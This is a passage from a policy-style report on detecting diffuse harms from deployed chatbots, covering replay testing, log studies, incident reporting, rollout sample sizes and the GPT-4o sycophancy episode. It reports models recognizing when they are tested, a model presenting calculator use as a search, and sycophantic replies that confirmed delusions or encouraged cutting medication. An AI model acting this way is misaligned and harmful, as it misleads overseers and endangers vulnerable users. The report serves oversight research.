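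Companies' ordinary usage data are a poor substitute for monitoring harm to users. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that figures such as clicks and retention measure whether a system serves the company's goals, which may not be the user's. For example, someone who gives up evenings with friends to talk to a chatbot looks like a satisfied customer in retention data.

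### How well propensity tests predict behavior in use

A propensity test is useful only if the model behaves with real users as it does with testers. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance at least showed a change in the same direction as real use. The share of unacceptable replies fell by 94% on the test, from 50% to 3%, and by an estimated 80% in real conversations. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so there was no reason to expect the two figures to match.

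*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic check at OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, they were right 92% of the time, compared with a near-chance 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

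The low score for difficult prompts is worrying because OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company uses those prompts in launch decisions. The company has no such prompt sets for the other kinds of misbehavior in the study, so the score may not apply to tests of reliance. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare and severe failures, which a sample of ordinary conversations will usually miss.

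Replay also has limits. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Its worst error involved a model that used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. Better engineering may fix this sort of error.

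Conversations relevant to emotional dependence are common enough to study. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.03% of messages, or about 60 in every 200,000, although bad replies to those messages are rarer. The more basic problem is that replay covers only one reply at a time, using user messages from conversations with an older model. If the new model draws people into longer or more intimate conversations, replay will not show it.

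Replay does help with another weakness of propensity tests, that models can often recognize them. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, this awareness has already influenced the results of behavior tests. In the replay study, GPT-5.2 labeled almost all items from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests included artificial coding tasks, so the gap might be smaller for conversations about loneliness.

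A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines a propensity test more than a capability test that the model passes. If a model writes a working attack on a browser, it has shown that it can, even if it recognized the test. But a model that gently encourages a lonely tester to turn back to their friends may behave differently with users.

Regulators and outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, and OpenAI found that predictions were worst where people's use of chatbots had changed most since they were collected. An outside check on emotional dependence would therefore need recent conversations,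 especially if people now confide in chatbots more than they did then.

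## Collecting evidence of harm from AI systems in use

Companies hold nearly all recent conversations with chatbots. Stein and colleagues explain that when one business builds an app on another's model, the app's developer receives what users type and the company hosting the model processes it. Governments and the public see almost none of this data. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) draws a parallel with social media, where platforms did not have to track harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about the effects on mental health until there was a crisis.

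### What company logs show

Chat logs are the most direct evidence of harm, because they record what the user and the chatbot wrote. In December 2025, researchers from Anthropic and two outside institutions analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a single week (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for several kinds of diffuse harm under the heading of disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

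A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: distorting the user's picture of reality, making moral judgments for the user, and taking over personal decisions. It also rated warning signs such as emotional attachment and dependence. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

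The most common of the three severe problems was potential for distorting reality, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In a typical case, the chatbot kept confirming a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

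Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted sending it. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe." The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they count only users who came back to the same conversation and said they regretted a message.

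Many users also do not know that anything has gone wrong. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted against their values, often with regret. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss most of the distorted beliefs.

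The study's biggest limitation for diffuse harm is that it looked at each conversation separately. A request for help with an awkward text message looks much the same whether it is the user's first or five hundredth. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, which protects privacy but rules out following people for years. To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. Problems became more common in these between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Their definition also leaves out most loss of skills.

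Companies also choose what to look for. *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a lawsuit filed in October 2026 over the death of a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut back on medication and hide this from doctors. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the model involved was an older one. Two days after the suit was filed, OpenAI and Anthropic each described new monitoring methods. OpenAI's were mainly meant to detect models that deceive or act without permission, and Anthropic's to detect users with malicious aims. Neither company's methods were designed mainly to catch bad advice given to an ordinary user who trusted it. OpenAI does estimate how many users show signs of emotional attachment, but it decides when to count them and whether to publish the result.

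### Designing a system for adverse event reports

An adverse event report starts with someone who noticed a harm, and it usually goes to a regulator. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to search for in the logs and describe what happened after the conversation ended. Proposals for AI differ on who must report, what counts as an event and who may see the reports.

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 existing reporting systems, covering products such as drugs, vaccines, aircraft and software. They recommend requiring reports from the main AI developers, who know most about how their systems fail, and accepting voluntary reports from everyone else. US drug regulation similarly requires reports from manufacturers and accepts voluntary ones from doctors and patients. Voluntary systems tend to miss many events, partly because people and companies that report can face lawsuits or penalties.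 The US aviation system encourages pilots to report mistakes by protecting them from some penalties, including license suspension. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless they were willfully negligent.

Events are harder to define for diffuse harms. Most legal definitions require something severe and identifiable. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a "serious incident" includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's draft form asks for the dates when an incident started, ended and came to light. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends over a year could not give a start date. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved how to count one model's harm to many people, which could be one incident or thousands.

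Regulators could require reports of every incident, however minor, so that analysts can see how small harms add up. This would create a lot of work for companies and regulators, and would still miss harms that nobody noticed. For user dependence on AI, it would make more sense to require companies to count warning signs in their logs every few months, using a regulator-approved method, and to report the totals alongside the number of users.

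All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues examined give the public at least some access to their data. Outside researchers have used the open database of drug reports to find side effects and drug interactions. The aviation system releases only anonymized reports. Reports about chatbots would often contain intimate conversations, so publishing them in full is unrealistic. But if only the regulator and the company could read them, nobody else could check whether the regulator had missed something. A reasonable compromise would be to publish counts and let approved researchers read the reports.

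A duty to report also needs a recipient, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds only three provisions across all 20 jurisdictions that state both a deadline and a penalty.

Some reporting is starting through existing channels. Taylor (*ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, August 2026) reported that ECRI, a US patient safety organization, had begun accepting reports of AI errors from healthcare providers. But a doctor can report a chatbot's role in an illness only after learning that the patient uses one. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical paper, recommends routinely asking about chatbot use when someone first develops psychosis. It also warns that the psychosis may have come first and led to heavy chatbot use.

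### How regulators find a signal in drug reports

A single report rarely proves that a drug caused an illness, since people who take drugs are often ill already. Drug safety staff therefore look for a signal, a pattern of reports strong enough to justify investigation. The process usually runs as follows:

1. Staff translate each report into standard terms, so that different descriptions of the same symptom count together, and remove duplicates.
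2. For each drug and each kind of event, they count the reports that mention both.
3. They compare how often the event appears in reports about that drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs.
4. If it appears unusually often, reviewers read the individual reports. They check whether the problem began after the patient started the drug, whether it went away when they stopped, and whether anything else could explain it.
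5. If the suspicion survives, researchers test it in data that also include people who had no problems, such as medical records.
6. The regulator decides whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

The usual tool for the third step is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a regulator had a database of reports about chatbots and wanted to know whether Chatbot A was associated with withdrawal from friends. The numbers in this example are invented.

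| | Withdrawal from friends | Any other problem | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 60 | *b* = 240 | 300 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 150 | *d* = 2,850 | 3,000 |

The ratio is (*a*/(*a*+*b*)) / (*c*/(*c*+*d*)), which here is (60/300) / (150/3,000), or 0.20/0.05 = 4. Withdrawal's share of reports is four times as large for Chatbot A as for its rivals. Chatbot A easily meets a common rule for flagging a pair for review, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

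This does not mean that its users are four times as likely to withdraw from their friends, because the table counts only reports, not how many people use each product. If Chatbot A has 1 million users and its rivals have 10 million, it has 60 reports of withdrawal per million users and they have 15. If Chatbot A also has 10 million users, it has only 6 per million, fewer than its rivals, but the ratio is still 4. The ratio is high in that case because Chatbot A's users report so few other problems.

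Dividing the number of reports by the number of users gives a rate of reporting, not a rate of harm. Sixty reports would mean 6,000 affected people if one affected user in 100 files a report and 60,000 if one in 1,000 does, but nobody knows which share is closer to the truth for chatbots.

Publicity can distort the ratio as well. If a news story about Chatbot A prompted another 90 users to report withdrawal, the ratio would rise from 4 to about 7.7 even if withdrawal had not become more common. Drug safety staff deal with this partly by checking when the reports arrived and whether they describe events from before the story.

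Another weakness of the ratio, especially for diffuse harm, is that it compares a product with others in the same database. If every chatbot led people to withdraw from their friends to the same extent, the ratio for each would be about 1 and none would stand out. The regulator would need to compare chatbots with something else, such as video games, or compare chatbot users with people who do not use them.

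The fifth step would also be difficult. For vaccines, US health agencies have the Vaccine Safety Datalink, and analysts can test its records repeatedly as they accumulate. No similar system links people's use of chatbots to their later health, friendships or work, so analysts would have no obvious way to follow up a signal about dependence.

### Incident databases and missing duties

Public incident databases collect reports of AI harm mainly from the news and from people who submit them. The AI Incident Database belongs to a nonprofit group, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs another. Anyone can use them to see which kinds of failure recur, but they contain only incidents that became public. Williams and Scurrell cite counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and consider these severe underestimates. The increase could come from more harm, more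 use of AI or more journalists looking for such stories.

News coverage favors sudden and terrible events. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify severity, 35 concerned a suicide. Only one drew mainly on police or medical documents. All 71 appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. This may reflect a surge of press interest, or it may be because the researchers screened only the first 100 results for each search, which could have favored recent stories. ChatGPT featured in 51 articles and Character.AI in 10. Chung and colleagues stress that these numbers cannot show which product is riskier, because they had no count of users.

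Incident databases can also help check whether companies do what regulators expect of them. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and other cases with little bearing on how companies oversee their systems. They then used a program to search the reports for words suggesting that the company had met requirements in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST.

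In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Among the incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% had no evidence of a report to the authorities. Companies acted more often once the harm was known, and 57.5% of incidents led to some sort of recall, suspension or removal. For the 219 incidents covered by data protection law, the public record usually contained too little information to judge.

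These figures show how rarely the public can tell whether anyone was monitoring an AI system. They do not show how often companies broke the law, because a company may have monitored its system or reported an incident without any journalist mentioning it. In many cases the company had no legal duty to do either, since the EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024 and the sample includes earlier incidents and other countries.

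Companies' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues emphasize that 87.5% of those 24 at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they partly judged whether a company had been monitoring by how the incident was detected, so much of this gap results from their method. Companies may also fix many of the problems they detect before anyone else hears of them, which would keep those cases out of the database.

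### Researchers' access to conversations

Outside researchers could ask questions that companies have little reason to ask, but they need data. Some estimate use from web traffic or build their own collections of conversations, such as WildChat. Stein and colleagues also mention asking users to donate their conversations. With consent, a researcher could combine these with regular questionnaires and follow the same person from one company's chatbot to another's, which no single company can easily do. But the donors would not be typical, because people embarrassed by how much they confide in a chatbot are probably among the least likely to share the transcripts.

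Removing names does not fully protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Companies could instead run outsiders' tests on their own systems and release only the totals. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their models, so OpenAI or Google could rate their own users' conversations in the same way. The companies' results could then be compared, provided an auditor could check that each had used the same method on a fair sample. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to some data from very large platforms.

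### What repeated surveys can add

Surveys give the least direct view of conversations with chatbots, but they can measure things that the other sources leave out. A statistics office or research institute can ask a representative sample of people how often they see friends, whether they feel lonely and how much they use chatbots. The sample includes people who never use chatbots and people who have been harmed without realizing it. Someone in the second group can report seeing friends less often even if they don't blame a chatbot.

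A single survey describes behavior at only one point in time. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. Of those users, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent more time with the AI. The survey is a useful starting point, but the 6% might have spent just as little time with friends before they used AI companions.

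The survey questions also have to stay the same from year to year. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, surveys put the share of users who turn to language models for mental health at 24% to 48.7%. If a country got the lower figure one year and the higher one the next from different surveys, it could not tell whether use had doubled, because "mental health" might mean treatment for depression in one questionnaire and advice after a bad day in the other.

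Surveying the same people repeatedly is more informative than surveying a new sample each year, because researchers can see whether a person's chatbot use rose before or after their social life shrank. This order doesn't prove that one caused the other, since losing a job might lead to both. The people who drop out of the study may also be the ones in most trouble. To detect a loss of skills, a survey would have to include tasks done without AI as well as questions.

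Researchers can add questions about AI to a survey at any time, but they cannot collect a baseline retroactively. To learn whether teenagers see less of their friends than they did before ChatGPT's release in 2022, they need a survey that already included questions about friends by then. Researchers can still collect baselines for newer habits, such as confiding in a voice assistant or letting an agent handle one's messages, but the opportunity is shrinking as more people adopt them.

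## Calculating how large and how long a staged rollout must be

Suppose that a company gives a new chatbot to 10,000 people and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. After a month, it finds no clear difference in how many people in each group have stopped seeing their friends, so it releases the new chatbot to everyone. The result is reassuring only if a study of that size would probably have revealed the harm. Anyone can check this in advance with four numbers:

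- The baseline rate is the share of people who would have the problem anyway.
- The effect size is the smallest increase that the study should be able to detect. Choosing it is a policy judgment about how much harm matters.
- The false-alarm rate is the chance that the study reports a difference when there is none. Researchers usually set it at 5%.
- Statistical power is the probability that the study detects an effect of the chosen size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%.

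### From four numbers to a sample size

Suppose 1.0% of people would withdraw from their friends without a new chatbot, and a regulator wants to know whether the chatbot raises this to 1.1%. Among 100 million users, that increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 100,000 more people withdrawing.

Even if the chatbot has no effect, two randomly chosen groups will differ slightly by chance. The typical size of this difference is called the standard error. With *n* people in each group, and rates of *p*₁ without the chatbot and *p*₂ with it, the standard error is the square root of (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

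To keep false alarms at 5%, analysts count a difference as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the study would detect it only half the time, because luck would push the result below the line as often as above it. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 2.80 in total. Setting *p*₂ − *p*₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

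*n* per group = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is 2.80 squared, calculated before rounding. The formula gives small sample sizes when the expected difference is large. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used it to plan a survey of drug quality. Earlier work in two other African countries had found that 12.3% of samples from official health facilities were substandard, compared with 28.2% from informal vendors. The researchers needed only 97 samples per group to detect a difference that large.

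For the chatbot, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.010879) / 0.001², or about 163,000 people per group. With groups of that size, about 1,630 people would withdraw from their friends in one group and 1,790 in the other. In the company's study of 10,000 people per group, the expected numbers are 100 and 110, and the study would detect the difference only about one time in ten. Any rise it detected would be at least 0.28 percentage points, nearly three times the true rise, because a smaller one would not be statistically significant.

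The table gives the number of people needed in each group for other baseline rates. The 0.15% row uses OpenAI's weekly figure for heightened emotional attachment.

| Baseline rate | To detect a 10% rise | To detect a 5% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15,000 | 58,000 |
| 1% | 163,000 | 637,000 |
| 0.15% | 1.1 million | 4.3 million |
| 10 in 100,000 | 16 million | 64 million |

The last row is roughly the worldwide annual suicide rate. To detect a 5% rise in it, a study would have to follow 64 million people with the chatbot and 64 million without it for a year. By then, about 320 more people would have died in the group with the chatbot. Almost no trial could detect this rise, but in a service with 100 million users it would mean 500 extra deaths a year.

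The usual error rates also reflect a value judgment. A 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect make sense for a scientist who worries most about announcing something untrue. A regulator might worry more about missing a harm. If it accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm to get the chance of a miss down to 5%, it would need only about 9% more people than usual. If it kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% and reduced the chance of a miss to 10%, it would need about a third more, based on the values in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations.

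### How a rollout compares with a trial

A staged rollout has a statistical advantage over an ordinary trial because everyone still waiting for the new version can serve as a comparison group. If that group is very large, chance variation in it hardly affects the result, and the number of people who must receive the new version falls by about half, to about 85,000 in the first example.

This calculation works only if the company chooses at random who gets the new version and measures the outcome in the same way for everyone. Counting something in chat logs costs little per person, but surveying a million people about their friendships is expensive.

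The formula also gives a minimum length for each stage. With a very large comparison group, the suicide example requires about 33 million people to use the new version for a year. A stage with 5 million users would have to last more than six and a half years. If the company replaced its model every couple of months, it would go through about 40 versions in that time, and the study would measure their average effect.

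Many people who are offered a feature never use it. If one person in ten does, the average effect on everyone offered it is a tenth of the effect on users. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people, so the first example would need nearly 16 million people per group instead of 163,000. Comparing only the people who chose to use the feature with those who did not would avoid this dilution but lose the benefit of randomization, since lonely people may be more likely to choose it.

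### What can be concluded from zero cases

Some harms are so rare that a study may not record any. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* people escape harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5%. A study with no cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read about operations with no reported complications.

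If 30,000 people try a companion app and none develops psychosis because of it, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. That would be 10,000 cases among 100 million users.

The best-known use of this reasoning in technology policy is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, which calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

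Measuring the death rate accurately would take much longer. If driverless cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, causing about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. That would take the hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and called for rules designed from the outset to change as the technology develops.

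Their argument only partly applies to chatbots. A popular chatbot can reach 30,000 people within minutes, so exposure is easy to accumulate, but recognizing a case of harm is much harder. Police record fatal crashes and know which cars were involved, whereas a company usually doesn't find out that a user has stopped seeing friends.

The rule of three also assumes that any case would count against the product, but many diffuse harms happen without AI too. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 30,000 would have about three a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If a company reported none, the most likely explanation might be that it had missed them. Loneliness and poor writing are too common for a count of zero, so only a comparison between groups is informative.

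### Harm that spreads beyond users

The calculations so far assume that one person's chatbot use doesn't affect anyone else. For diffuse harms, this is often false. Someone who never uses a companion app may still become lonelier if their friends start spending their evenings on one. A student who avoids AI may learn less if teachers redesign a course for those who use it.

This kind of spillover can hide a harm from a trial that randomizes individual users. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of severe loneliness from 1.0% to 1.3% among its users and, because they spend less time with their friends, to 1.2% among those friends. If the friends are the comparison group, the measured difference is only 0.1 percentage points. Detecting this reliably would take about 194,000 people per group, compared with 20,000 for the full 0.3 points. Even then, the estimate would be a third of the true effect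 on users and would leave out the effect on non-users.

The usual solution is to randomize whole towns or regions, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group as that person. But people in a region share schools, employers and local news, which makes them somewhat alike, and each additional person adds less information than a stranger from elsewhere would. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

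design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people studied in each region, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes of people in the same region are. *ρ* is 0 if outcomes are no more alike within a region than between regions, and 1 if everyone in a region has the same outcome.

Even a very small *ρ* matters when regions are large. With 10,000 people per region and a *ρ* of 0.001, the design effect is about 11. The first example would then need 1.8 million people per group instead of 163,000, spread across 180 regions in each group.

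Studying more people in each region barely reduces the number of regions needed. With a *ρ* of 0.001, a region can never contribute more information than 1,000 independent people, however many live there. Even if each region had a million people, the study would still need 164 regions per group. Few countries have that many regions with separate social lives and job markets. The smallest rise that a trial randomizing the 50 US states could detect is from 1% to about 1.3%.

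Researchers can improve on this by measuring each region before the rollout and comparing changes instead of levels, which removes the effect of lasting differences between regions. They would still have trouble keeping the regions separate. Friends talk across state lines, employers recruit nationally, and people anywhere can read text written with a chatbot in one region. Job losses or changes in public debate may affect the whole country, which would leave researchers no separate groups to randomize.

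### Slow harms, unusual users and repeated tests

Adding users can't make up for a short rollout if the harm takes time to appear. If someone's unaided writing gets worse only after two years of regular use, a two-month rollout won't detect the harm, whether it has 10,000 users or 100 million. Once the rollout is complete, everyone has the new version, so there is no longer a comparison group.

A company can keep a comparison group by withholding the new version from a small random share of users for a year or more. This is easy for a single feature but difficult for a whole chatbot, since users without the new version can switch to a competitor. The comparison also cannot reveal a harm that both versions cause equally.

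Early users also often differ from later ones. People who volunteer to try a new product may be more confident with technology and less likely to be misled by it. They may also be keener on chatbots, which could make them more prone to dependence. Choosing at random from existing users avoids the volunteer problem, but it can't include people who will join only once the product is widespread.

A study can be far smaller if it recruits only people who are especially vulnerable. Suppose that 1% of users are vulnerable, and that a new chatbot doubles their rate of serious withdrawal from 10% to 20% and affects no one else. Across all users, this could produce the same rise from 1.0% to 1.1% as before, which takes 163,000 people per group to detect. Among vulnerable users alone, about 200 per group would be enough. The researchers would have to screen about 40,000 people to find those 400, and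 would need to know beforehand what makes someone vulnerable. If they do, a targeted study is probably a better use of money than a bigger rollout.

Staff running a staged rollout are also likely to check the data at every stage, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If they test the data at ten evenly spaced stages and stop the first time the difference passes 1.96 standard errors, the overall false-alarm rate is about 19% instead of 5%. Testing at the 1% level each time lowers the rate to about 5% but requires a somewhat larger study. Alarms that run continuously need a similar correction.

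Repeated looks at the data can also give false reassurance. The first stages of a rollout are the smallest, so they have the least power. If a company expands whenever a result is not statistically significant, it may pass through several stages that had little chance of detecting harm.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These calculations can be applied to the published result of a recent experiment on politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

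The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) over eight weeks, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that people could refuse to have with a real chatbot.

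A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect it will detect with a stated power. When comparing the averages of two groups of *n* people each, with 80% power, it is 2.80 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and the minimum detectable effect between any two was 0.12 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, that is about 6 percentage points.

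The covert chatbot's measured effect was less than a third of this. A study would need about 13,600 people per group to reliably detect a true effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and about 39,000 per group to detect a shift of 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no question.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they ignore what the researchers knew about participants' earlier views. If those views explained half of the variation in later views, the minimum detectable effect would fall to about 0.09. Comparing the covert group with everyone who had used the ordinary chatbot, before any of them had the open conversation, would lower it to about 0.07, which is still twice the measured effect.

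The experiment gives good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind is much weaker than open persuasion. On the simplest assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the top of that range is a third of the open conversation's effect. The large effect in the third group also shows that the questions could detect a change of opinion.

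The experiment is much weaker evidence that covert persuasion is harmless. A real shift of 1 percentage point would change the answers of a million people among 100 million users, enough to decide a close vote. A politically slanted chatbot would push everyone the same way, whereas the one in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. Most of a participant's friends were not using the covert chatbot, so the experiment could not measure the effect of a whole community hearing the same arguments.

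The number of people a study needs also depends on when researchers question them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive chat with GPT-4o was still present a month later. Detecting an effect that has shrunk to 40% of its original size takes about six times as many people as detecting the original effect.

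Some of the evidence on emotional dependence looks weaker by the same calculation. The 21-day trial that found no overall effect of an AI companion on loneliness had 183 participants. If half of them used the companion, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.41 standard deviations, more than three times that of the persuasion experiment. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would lower this minimum, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

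### A checklist for claims that no harm was seen

A regulator can ask these questions when a company reports no harm from a rollout. If the company can't answer the first two, its result is very little evidence of safety.

1. What was the smallest harm the study could reliably detect? The company should have calculated this before the rollout, but outsiders can estimate it from the group sizes and the baseline rate.
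2. How much harm is still compatible with the result? The worst plausible figure is the end of the confidence interval that shows the most harm. Multiplying it by the expected number of users gives the number of people who could be affected.
3. Could the measure have picked up the harm at all? It is reassuring if the same questions or logs have revealed a similar harm elsewhere.
4. Were people in the comparison group affected too? If their friends, classmates or colleagues had the new version, the true harm may be larger than the difference between the groups.
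5. If the company randomized regions, how many were there? Twenty regions with a million people each may give less information than 30,000 unrelated people.
6. Did the study run for longer than the harm takes to develop, and did a comparison group remain until the end?
7. Who took part, and who dropped out? A result from healthy adults who finished the study may not hold for teenagers, or for people who left because they were doing badly.
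8. Did the company choose its outcomes, dates and statistical tests in advance? If it measured 20 outcomes for six months, it could report only those that showed no harm, or only the months in which nothing appeared.

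## What staged releases and regulatory sandboxes have revealed

A rollout can include enough people and still miss a problem if the company measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, so the company released it to everyone. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy.

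### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use all seemed favorable. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. No pre-release check specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the review. The company released the new version because of the favorable results, despite the testers' misgivings.

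The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained and shared examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

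OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating used in the A/B test. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

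A harm that users like can look like a benefit in ordinary product data, as the user ratings that Sharma and colleagues analyzed suggested. To detect such a harm, a company needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. Anthropic used one for sycophancy in a 2026 study that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. An automated classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree with people who wanted personal guidance, and whether it praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The classifier labeled 9% of these conversations sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

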